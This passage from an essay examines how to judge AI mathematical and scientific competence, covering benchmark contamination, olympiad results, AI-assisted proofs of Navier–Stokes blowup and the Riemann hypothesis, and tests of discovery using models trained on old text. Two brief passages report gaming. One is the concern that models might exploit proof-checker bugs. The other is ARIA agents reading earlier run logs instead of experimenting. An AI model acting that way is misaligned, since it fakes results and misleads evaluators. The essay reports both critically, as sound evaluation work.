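A more demanding alteration changes the method a problem needs. For example, completing the square finds the smallest value of x² − 6x, but not of x³ − 6x for positive x. *MATH-Perturb* (Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, 2025) made changes of this sort to 279 hard competition problems. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points, and models sometimes used the old method although it no longer applied. Some of the drop occurred because the new problems were harder, so the figure overstates reliance on memory.

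### New competitions and private collections

Altered problems still resemble their originals, so a competition held after developers finished training a model is a better source of unseen problems. Mislav Balunović and colleagues built the website MathArena to test models on each competition soon after its problems appear. Their comparison with human results suggested that many models had done suspiciously well on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose problems had been online for some time.

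However, people who set competitions often reinvent problems without knowing it, so a new competition can include problems that are already online. When the 2025 AIME took place, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who runs the AdderBoard contest, was surprised that even very small models solved some of it. He searched the web and found the first problem on Quora and one much like the third on a mathematics forum.

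Another drawback of the AIME is that it grades only the final answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, and not the working. In March 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues had human judges grade full proofs from leading models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems were only hours old. *Proof or Bluff?* reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the marks and every other model less than 5%. Several of these models had been doing well on the AIME, often finding correct answers without being able to show why they were correct.

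Private collections use problems that are not on the web. Epoch AI, a research organisation, commissioned mathematicians to write hundreds of original problems for *FrontierMath* (Elliot Glazer and colleagues, 2024). Each has a definite answer, such as a very large number, that a script can check and a model is very unlikely to guess. The best models solved less than 2% of the problems at launch. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems.

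A developer may have access to problems that are hidden from the public. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the original problems and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when the company announced a high score in December 2024. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but outsiders cannot check whether it kept that agreement. A judge should give more weight to scores on problems that the developer has never had.

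The last remedy is to use open research problems, which have no known answer to leak. But someone has to check that they are open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of Erdős's problems, pointed out that he marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution himself. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers, which was useful to Bloom but showed skill at searching the literature, not at solving the problems.

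### Taking the geometry solver out

These remedies establish that a problem is new to the system. Judging learned competence also requires knowing whether the system solved the problem using parts that people wrote for mathematics. Developers removed most of those parts over about ten years, and scores fell sharply at first.

In 2015, GeoS, a program from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, answered geometry questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In an example given by GeekWire, a triangle ABC is inscribed in a circle with centre O and diameter AC. AB equals AO, and the task is to find the angle ABO. AO and BO are both radii, so the triangle ABO has three equal sides and the angle is 60°. GeoS translated the text and the diagram into formulas, turning the question into "Is(MeasureOf(ABO), What)". It then calculated the answer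 and compared it with the multiple-choice options. It got 49% of the questions right, equivalent to about 500 out of 800 on the mathematics test and close to the human average.

People had written both the vocabulary of relations, such as "MeasureOf", and the solver that did the geometry, so the program deserves credit mainly for reading the question, which was the harder problem at the time. It could not have attempted a question about percentages.

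In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019), David Saxton and colleagues at DeepMind trained general networks, built to turn one sequence of characters into another, on school mathematics from arithmetic to probability. They used about two million machine-generated questions of each type and gave the networks no calculator or rules of algebra. The best network, a transformer, solved 76% of new questions like those in training and about 50% of questions that went beyond the training range, for instance with larger numbers. It answered 6 when asked to add seven 1s together. On 40 questions from British exams for 16-year-olds, it got 14 right, roughly a grade E.

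In 2019, a system that had learned all its mathematics was clearly worse at it than a schoolchild, but learned systems could already do well in narrower areas. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019), Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained a transformer on integration, the reverse of differentiation. Because integration is difficult and differentiation is mechanical, they generated examples backwards. A program picked a random function such as x² sin x, differentiated it to get 2x sin x + x² cos x, and used the derivative as the question and the original function as the answer. The network solved more than 98% of 500 new integrals, while the commercial program Mathematica, limited to 30 seconds each, solved 84%.

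Ernest Davis objected that Lample and Charton had made the test problems in the same way as the training problems, whereas Mathematica's engineers had to prepare for whatever users might ask. Later experiments supported his objection by showing that changing only the numbers in a simple integral could make the network fail. The network had learned much more about integrals like those it had trained on than about integration in general.

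### Two olympiads

The best mathematical systems of 2024 returned to using some built-in parts. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trieu Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which combined a language model with a deduction engine. The engine applied rules of geometry until it could draw no new conclusions. The language model then added something to the diagram, and the engine started again. For instance, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to add the midpoint of the third side, because the line from there to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two matching halves.

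AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMOs), almost as many as an average gold medallist. Trinh and colleagues also tested the built-in engine without the language model, as a judge of learned competence would want. The engine, which involves no learning, solved 14 problems, more than half of AlphaGeometry's total. The language model's suggestions accounted for the other 11.

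Google DeepMind tested an improved version of AlphaGeometry on the 2024 IMO problems, together with AlphaProof, which handled algebra and number theory. AlphaProof had trained on millions of statements written in the formal language Lean. For the hardest problems, it also generated variations during the contest and trained on those. A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested a general language model that worked in ordinary mathematical English on the IMO problems.

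| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | OpenAI's model and Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42, one point short of gold | 35 of 42 each, a gold-medal score |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 each |
| Input | formal versions that people had translated | the official wording |
| Time taken | from seconds to three days | two sessions of 4.5 hours, as for students |
| Help with checking | Lean and a geometry engine | no formal checker |
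| Grading | two prominent mathematicians | former medallists for OpenAI, the IMO's own graders for Google |

The 2025 entries scored higher than their predecessors without the formal language, the geometry engine or the human translators. This is the same kind of evidence DeepMind got by removing human games from AlphaGo, although the comparison is less exact because the problems had also changed, as had nearly everything else about the systems. The improvement was also strikingly fast, since nearly all models had failed to write acceptable proofs that spring.

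The developers had still prepared their systems. Google said that it gave Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and general hints for approaching IMO questions. OpenAI described its methods as general-purpose and published few details. Solutions and hints count as experience or instruction rather than as a module that does the mathematics, and human contestants also get plenty of coaching. The olympiad results are therefore good evidence of learned competence, at least in mathematics that an exceptional 18-year-old can do within a few hours.

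### Beyond the answer key

By September 2026 the private research problems had also become too easy to measure much further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of FrontierMath Tier 4, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. The set is so small that the gap of nearly ten points between the top two models amounts to about five problems.

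Open problems have no such limit, and in 2026 AI systems solved a great many, including some of the best known:

- In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. If you place many points on a plane, some pairs will be exactly one unit apart, and Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* reports that the model was a general-purpose one and worked without step-by-step guidance.
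- In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.
- In October OpenAI released hundreds of other results at once. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop".
- In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

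Few people expected AI to solve Millennium Prize problems this quickly. Williams recalls that skilled forecasters had given AI a 10% chance of solving another one by the end of the year. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. AI systems solved two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, in very different ways.

### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

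The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex forms that spirals inward and becomes ever thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite.

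OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a large number of copies of an unreleased model, working as agents, found the proof:

1. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some had to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can blow up.
2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). They proved that such a fluid can blow up even without an outside force.
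3. The staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. After a while the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting it into Lean and verifying it.

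The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem and produced about 130 billion tokens. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the project's computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

In OpenAI's account, Lean confirmed the proof at the end but did not guide the search. The agents did the mathematics, and the staff chose the problem, decided where to direct effort and arranged for ideas to spread. Those decisions matter in research. A professor who tells a student to drop one problem and apply a new trick to another has made a real contribution to the result, even without writing any of the proof.

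The proof also depended on earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed a way to construct a blowup by stacking an infinite series of flows. Tao (2026) explained that each step adds a small, rapidly varying correction to the existing flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify the correction exponentially until it dominates, and the next correction is then added. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the total force was too rough for the official problem. The AI systems found a way to keep the total smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story.

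### Who should get the credit

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the same family of problems for almost a year. They used Claude and Codex extensively, and in August they had a proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. OpenAI says it started its own project on September 1 after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and later realised the rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster.

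Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI benefited from more than a rumour. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes him as saying he asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. Buckmaster says he was told that the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

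The mathematics partly supports both sides. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's, but that, according to Bubeck, its solution to the Euler problem was completely different. The similar method is weak evidence of copying, because both teams had access to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. The Euler result is better evidence of the model's own ability, since it needs no outside force and Alpöge and Buckmaster had not proved that version. But nobody outside OpenAI can check the training data, so a judge can't be certain that the decisive idea for Navier–Stokes was new to the model.

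There is also some doubt about the choice of problem. The official wording lets a solver apply an outside force to produce a blowup. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett calls this a controversial loophole. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup without any force, again with a great deal of help from AI. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) notes that they followed one of the routes experts had expected. They used a computer to construct an approximate solution that keeps repeating its shape at smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

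### Seventeen million lines

Prime numbers become rarer as you count higher, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies a tight limit on the formula's error. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved much closer collaboration with Claude than OpenAI's proof of blowup did with its own model. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that, by his account, he began with an easier version of the question, then steered the work towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude's crucial suggestion came near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres,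 2026) cites Quanta's description of months of repeated, expert-guided work. By contrast, most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

This proof also draws on a much broader range of human mathematics. Tao says that, on a very early look, it appears to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and other fields. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist quoted by Quanta, thinks it relies on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathematicians will need some time to identify what Claude and Alpöge added to the existing knowledge they combined.

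One reason is that there is no paper. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, having found that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Confidence in the proof therefore rests on software. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, reports four checks:

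- Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The last check mattered because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. Some people worried that a model told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead, although Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked. He therefore wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and this checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's code.

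Claude probably used Lean while writing the proof as well as for the final check, since it's hard to imagine anyone producing 17 million lines that compile without running it along the way. If so, the rule for tools would require a separate test of whether Claude can find the errors in a faulty proof unaided. Comparison with another proof released the same day gives an idea of how much the formal version helped. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, and mathematicians were still working through it after the Lean code had passed.

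### What the proofs say about competence

A correct proof of a famous conjecture is stronger evidence of high ability than any score on a list of questions, because no answer key exists to memorise, thousands of capable people have failed to find a proof, and a checker can detect a flawed one. It is no longer reasonable to claim that AI systems only reproduce existing mathematics.

A proof does not show how reliable a system is. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and reported solving one, but it moved agents off the others before they had much time. Of the hundreds of results it released in October, Williams counts 706 and Quanta 377, and neither figure includes the failures. Without the number of failures, a reader can't tell whether a system proved 300 theorems in 400 attempts or in 40,000. Fresh problem sets are much less interesting than open conjectures, but they give a success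 rate, which a judge needs to predict how a system will do on the next problem.

Which system has the competence also matters. The Navier–Stokes result came from a large group of agents with code, a copy of the internet and staff who decided what to try next. The Riemann hypothesis result came from Claude working with an expert who had been interested in the problem since he was a student. Neither result measures what one copy of the model could do alone in an afternoon. The 2025 olympiad is a better guide to that, although its problems are far easier.

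Whether the evidence supports a claim of mathematical competence therefore depends on how the claim is worded. AI systems with enough computing power and some human direction can prove theorems that the best mathematicians could not. The claim that a particular model is a better mathematician than any human needs more evidence, because research also involves choosing worthwhile questions and explaining the answers so that others can use them. In the Navier–Stokes project, people chose the question, and nobody has yet explained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

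## Testing for discovery by limiting what a system has read

A tester who controls a model's training data can avoid the kind of doubt that surrounds OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. If a model has read nothing written after a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and makes a discovery that people made later, it can't have copied the discovery from them.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for AGI in February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit. Developers would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* also quotes him defining AGI as a system that can use the full range of human cognitive abilities.

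General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) retraces how Einstein developed the theory. In 1907 he realized that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and he concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. In 1912 and 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann looked for equations to express this. They came very close, but abandoned the right approach because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravity. Einstein completed the equations in November 1915, a week after showing that his theory accounted for a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

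A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in his 1907 review of relativity, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would have read both papers. It would still have to find the curvature of spacetime and the field equations, which took Einstein years, but it would already have the equivalence idea, which he called the happiest thought of his life. Testing for that idea as well would require a cutoff of 1906.

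### A protocol for repeating a discovery

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues published a more general procedure in Communications of the ACM under the name "Einstein Test". It works for any historical breakthrough:

1. The developers submit the system's architecture, specification and training procedure to a testing team.
2. An expert committee picks a breakthrough without telling the developers in advance. It assembles all the knowledge available before the breakthrough and removes everything later. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test, but may learn from nothing else.
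3. The testing team tells the system which unsolved problem to work on, in words that do not point towards the solution.
4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the data. If the experiment was not feasible, they say so, and the system may design its own approach, which the experts must then have carried out.
5. The system runs until it says it has finished, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. The experts compare its answer with the historical one, and it passes if its theory is formally equivalent or better.

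With the first two steps, a judge of learned competence could answer most questions about priors and training data, because outsiders would see the design and choose the data. Benrimoh and colleagues think the result would be unambiguous, since a system either reproduces the breakthrough or does not. But they leave several decisions to future organisers, including the limits on time and computing power, the rules for deciding whether two theories match, and the number of breakthroughs a system must reproduce. Until somebody settles these, judges could reach different verdicts.

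Hints are hard to avoid in the third step, even in their own example. For special relativity, they suggest challenging the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks, but mentioning time dilation gives away part of the answer. Before 1905, physicists were not looking for an explanation of slow clocks. They had equations with a second time variable, which Henri Poincaré regarded as fictitious, and Einstein's radical step was to treat it as real time.

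The protocol also has a forward-looking version, in which a system gets all current knowledge and has to produce a new breakthrough. The mathematical proofs of 2026 already resemble this version. The historical version has the advantage that the judges know the answer, but it requires training a new model on old text, because all commercial models were trained on text about relativity.

### Models that have read only old text

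Several groups have tried this kind of test. Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis produced GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters trained on text written before 1900. Hla then trained it on additional physics texts from the period, trained it to hold a conversation, and finished with reinforcement learning that he called "discovery RL". A companion model, GPT-1905, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers, with a cutoff just before special relativity.

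Hla then prompted GPT-1900 with the evidence behind later discoveries. One prompt concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Dim blue light can do this where bright red light cannot, which makes sense if light comes in packets and each blue packet carries more energy than a red one. Another prompt described an observer in an accelerating elevator. Hla reported that some answers pointed in the right direction, such as the idea that light comes in definite quantities of energy, but none came close to a worked-out theory. The elevator prompt is also a very large hint, because Einstein's achievement was to imagine the elevator and see why it mattered. A model that is given the elevator and comments on it doesn't have to do the hardest part.

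Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, the copyright cutoff in the United States. They have not yet tested it on a great discovery, but they did test whether it could learn something its training text could not have covered. They showed it several short programs in Python, a language from 1991, and asked it to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem.

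talkie solved only problems that needed a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In its best solution, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copies an example and alters one character could also succeed by luck within 100 attempts. Models trained on the web did far better, as one would expect, because the web is full of code. The more interesting result is that larger models trained on old text did slightly better than smaller ones.

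Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They trained it for about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens, and were stricter than Hla or Levine and colleagues about keeping modern language out. They compared it with the other models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, and on dating and describing historical events from before each model's cutoff.

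| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | not tested |

The questions usually have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM scored barely above that on the harder questions. The tests' modern wording explains some of the gap between these models and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in the style of around 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Even so, a model that can't reliably answer a schoolchild's science questions would not be able to discover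 general relativity, and its failure to do so is no evidence about what a stronger model could do with the same books.

### Why old text is hard to use

Old text is scarce, which makes it hard to get a stronger model by training a bigger one on more text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie's 260 billion. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model roughly as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be much better than talkie but still far behind the models that prove new theorems. An earlier cutoff leaves even less text. For relativity, much of the important material is also in German, and all three projects used mainly English.

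The quality of the text is also poor. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software has to read scanned pages, and in one copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* it turned "everything" into "everytliinff". Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from such text as from the same works transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI systems read the scans more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which the test is meant to keep from the model.

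When asked about the president in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such later facts can also get in through modern introductions to old books or wrong dates in library records. Luo and colleagues traced one leak, which included information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the training data for TypewriterLM. Their source had filed journals under the year each series began, so a journal founded before 1913 could bring in volumes from decades later. Hla found post-1900 text in GPT-1900's standard training data and built a separate version without it, according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

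The measured leaks are small. Luo and colleagues tested the models on more than a thousand events after their cutoffs, and even by a lenient standard talkie showed some knowledge of only 0.9% of them and TypewriterLM 0.6%. But these models also can't recall most of their training data, so the data probably contain more leaks than the answers reveal. For a test of discovery, the average rate also matters less than whether the particular idea being tested leaked. A single modern footnote explaining that gravity is curvature could invalidate a test of whether a model can discover general relativity, and a more capable model would be more likely to learn from that footnote.

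Developers can also let modern knowledge in after the main training. A model trained only on old books just continues text, so it needs further training to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version answered in listicles, a format that nobody used in 1930. The same process could pass on physics as easily as style, since a grader trained on relativity may give higher scores to answers that sound relativistic.

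Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by taking the answers in their practice conversations from documents written before 1913. Apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this", every word in an answer had to come from the source passage. They still used Claude to write questions to match the first thousand answers, so the separation was incomplete. TypewriterLM followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, which had trained on answers written freely by a modern model, so a strict approach need not make a model much less useful.

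### Asking a modern model to forget

Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 would be much cheaper. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on three models from 2024 and 2025. The hardest questions did not mention the event after the cutoff date, but their answers depended on it. On these, GPT-4o gave the answer appropriate to the earlier date only 50.5% of the time. Asking it to think step by step reduced this to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later facts. Having it first restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts from before that date raised the score to 66.4%.

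This is a serious problem for tests of discovery, because finding a new theory takes a long chain of reasoning. The problem would remain even if newer models are better at staying in character, because a model that plays a physicist of 1911 perfectly still has general relativity in its parameters. An outsider can't tell whether that knowledge guided its apparently original ideas.

A tester might instead hide which discovery is being tested. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, so that a model has to reconstruct the solution. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, published in October 2026, shows how this approach can go wrong. Researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model five scientific disputes, three historical and two invented, and asked it to pick which of two explanations in each reinterpreted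 the known facts. One dispute was between Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept an undetectable medium called the ether. The model saw each dispute 12 times with the real names and 12 times with arbitrary labels instead.

| Dispute | Real names | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust dimming distant stars | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or the ether | 100% | 100% |
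| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| The two invented disputes | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

In a further round without the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data, the model scored 53%. Guessing would score 50%. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling rather than judging. But recall can't explain the large drop on the invented disputes, which have no history. Real names also carry meaning, so removing them makes a problem harder to understand as well as harder to recognise. With only five disputes and one fairly small model, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

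The result for relativity is more convincing. The model got that dispute right every time, even with arbitrary labels, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the quantities are called. This makes relativity, the theory at the centre of the Einstein Test, especially hard to disguise. A tester would have to change the mathematics as well as the labels, and inventing a different universe would be simpler than that.

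### Worlds that nobody has written about

In 2026, the British research funder ARIA built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. It keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data. A modern model can therefore take the test without any limit on what it has read, because none of that material contains the answers.

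ARIA's harness, called Albert, gives the model several roles. The explorer makes initial observations with the world's three to six instruments. The theorist then proposes hypotheses and experiments, the director picks an experiment, and the technician carries it out. The model repeats this cycle for up to 24 hours, summarising old results when they no longer fit in its context window, and then submits a theory. Other models count how many of the hidden rules the theory contains.

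According to ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics world. These results date from June, before GPT-6 Astra, and scores had risen steeply over the previous six months.

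ARIA's scoring is generous because it counts only the best of three runs in each world and takes nothing off for wrong rules, so a model could gain by submitting many guesses. In early runs, when logs of previous attempts were visible, some agents read them instead of doing experiments, so ARIA had to isolate each run.

Still, the benchmark is good evidence against the view that language models can only repeat laws they have read. It is weaker evidence about revolutionary discoveries, because people designed the rules, and the model has both an assurance that there are rules to find and instruments that can reveal them. Physicists in 1907 had no such assurance, since Newton's theory of gravity worked extremely well. ARIA also raises the concern that if models help to design such test worlds, the rules may be of kinds that models find easy.

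### Whether language models can make the leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this difference is fundamental. He divides reasoning into three kinds. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction proposes a cause for something surprising. A doctor who matches symptoms to a known disease is using an ordinary form of abduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy thinks language models can do this. He denies that they can do a harder form, which invents an explanation that no text yet contains.

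General relativity is his main example. In Newton's physics, mass determines both how strongly gravity pulls on an object and how hard the object is to accelerate. The two effects cancel, so everything falls at the same rate. Experiments had confirmed that the two kinds of mass agree to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory didn't explain why. In an elevator accelerating through empty space, released objects seem to fall together because the floor accelerates toward them all, so no coincidence is needed.

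Zahavy argues that induction could not have led Einstein to the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, because Newton's predictions had almost no error to learn from. Astronomers explained the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, by supposing that an undiscovered planet existed. He argues that deduction could not have produced the idea either, because it is a premise of general relativity. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's premises. But he thinks Einstein found them by imagining what an observer would feel, and that a system that has only read text is "structurally incapable" of this. His remedy is a world model, a learned simulation of physical surroundings in which a system can act, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable.

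None of the models trained on old text reproduced Einstein's discovery, but they also failed at much easier tasks, so they may have missed it for reasons other than a lack of physical experience.

The mathematics of 2026 is a better test. To disprove the unit distance conjecture, a model had to come up with an arrangement of points that mathematicians had missed. No rule of logic determines which arrangement to try. Someone has to propose a promising one and then check that it works, which looks a lot like abduction. Zahavy's definitions leave out this step by treating a proof that Lean accepts as pure deduction, which he had already conceded machines were mastering. He says his proposal about world models applies only to the physical sciences, but he also holds that every field needs the leap, with the "abstract landscape of formal systems" replacing the physical world in mathematics. If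 so, language models have probably made some leaps of this kind already.

Other parts of his case have also weakened. He doubted that models could invent new physics when they struggled to work out the rules of arithmetic, but even the 62-parameter adder worked them out. He regards the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of abduction that lacks physical interaction. But the best models can now master the ARC-AGI-3 games, which involve the "thinking by doing" that he considered missing, though in a setting much simpler than the physical world.

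Zahavy also concludes too quickly that nothing in the data gave a reason to look beyond Newton's theory of gravity. In that theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, whereas special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy himself thinks an AI system could notice contradictions between theories. A system that looks for them would have had a reason to replace Newton's theory, even though the theory's predictions were excellent.

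The argument's remaining claim is that AI systems have not yet produced a new set of premises for a science. The 2026 proofs all start from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, and people had posed the famous problems. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, identify the same gap in physics. They observe that early AI systems looked for equations, while recent successes such as AlphaFold make excellent predictions without offering a theory, which is almost the reverse of how physics developed. They think AI still lacks the ability to pose the right questions and invent the principles that guide a new theory. The evidence that AI systems have not done this yet is much stronger than the evidence that they are structurally incapable of it.

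### A test that almost everyone would fail

Hardly any human could pass the 1911 test. Lorentz and Poincaré, who came close to special relativity, did not find general relativity, and Einstein needed eight years and Grossmann's help to do so. If AGI means the ability of a typical person, or even of a typical physicist, failing the test is not evidence that a system lacks it.

Hassabis can reply that his definition covers the full range of human abilities, including Einstein's. AGI would then have to match the best that humans can do, and a system that could never make such a discovery would not qualify. This reply is consistent, but it sets a standard far above the median adult, the benchmark in Google DeepMind's own cognitive framework. Even a system that passed the test would not necessarily be AGI by Hassabis's definition, because human abilities include much more than physics.

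The comparison with people is also unclear. Thousands of physicists were working in 1911, and we remember the one who succeeded. A developer could likewise run 10,000 copies of a model and report only the one that found the right equations. The organisers would have to decide whether to compare these copies with one person or with the whole profession, and how many wrong theories the system may submit.

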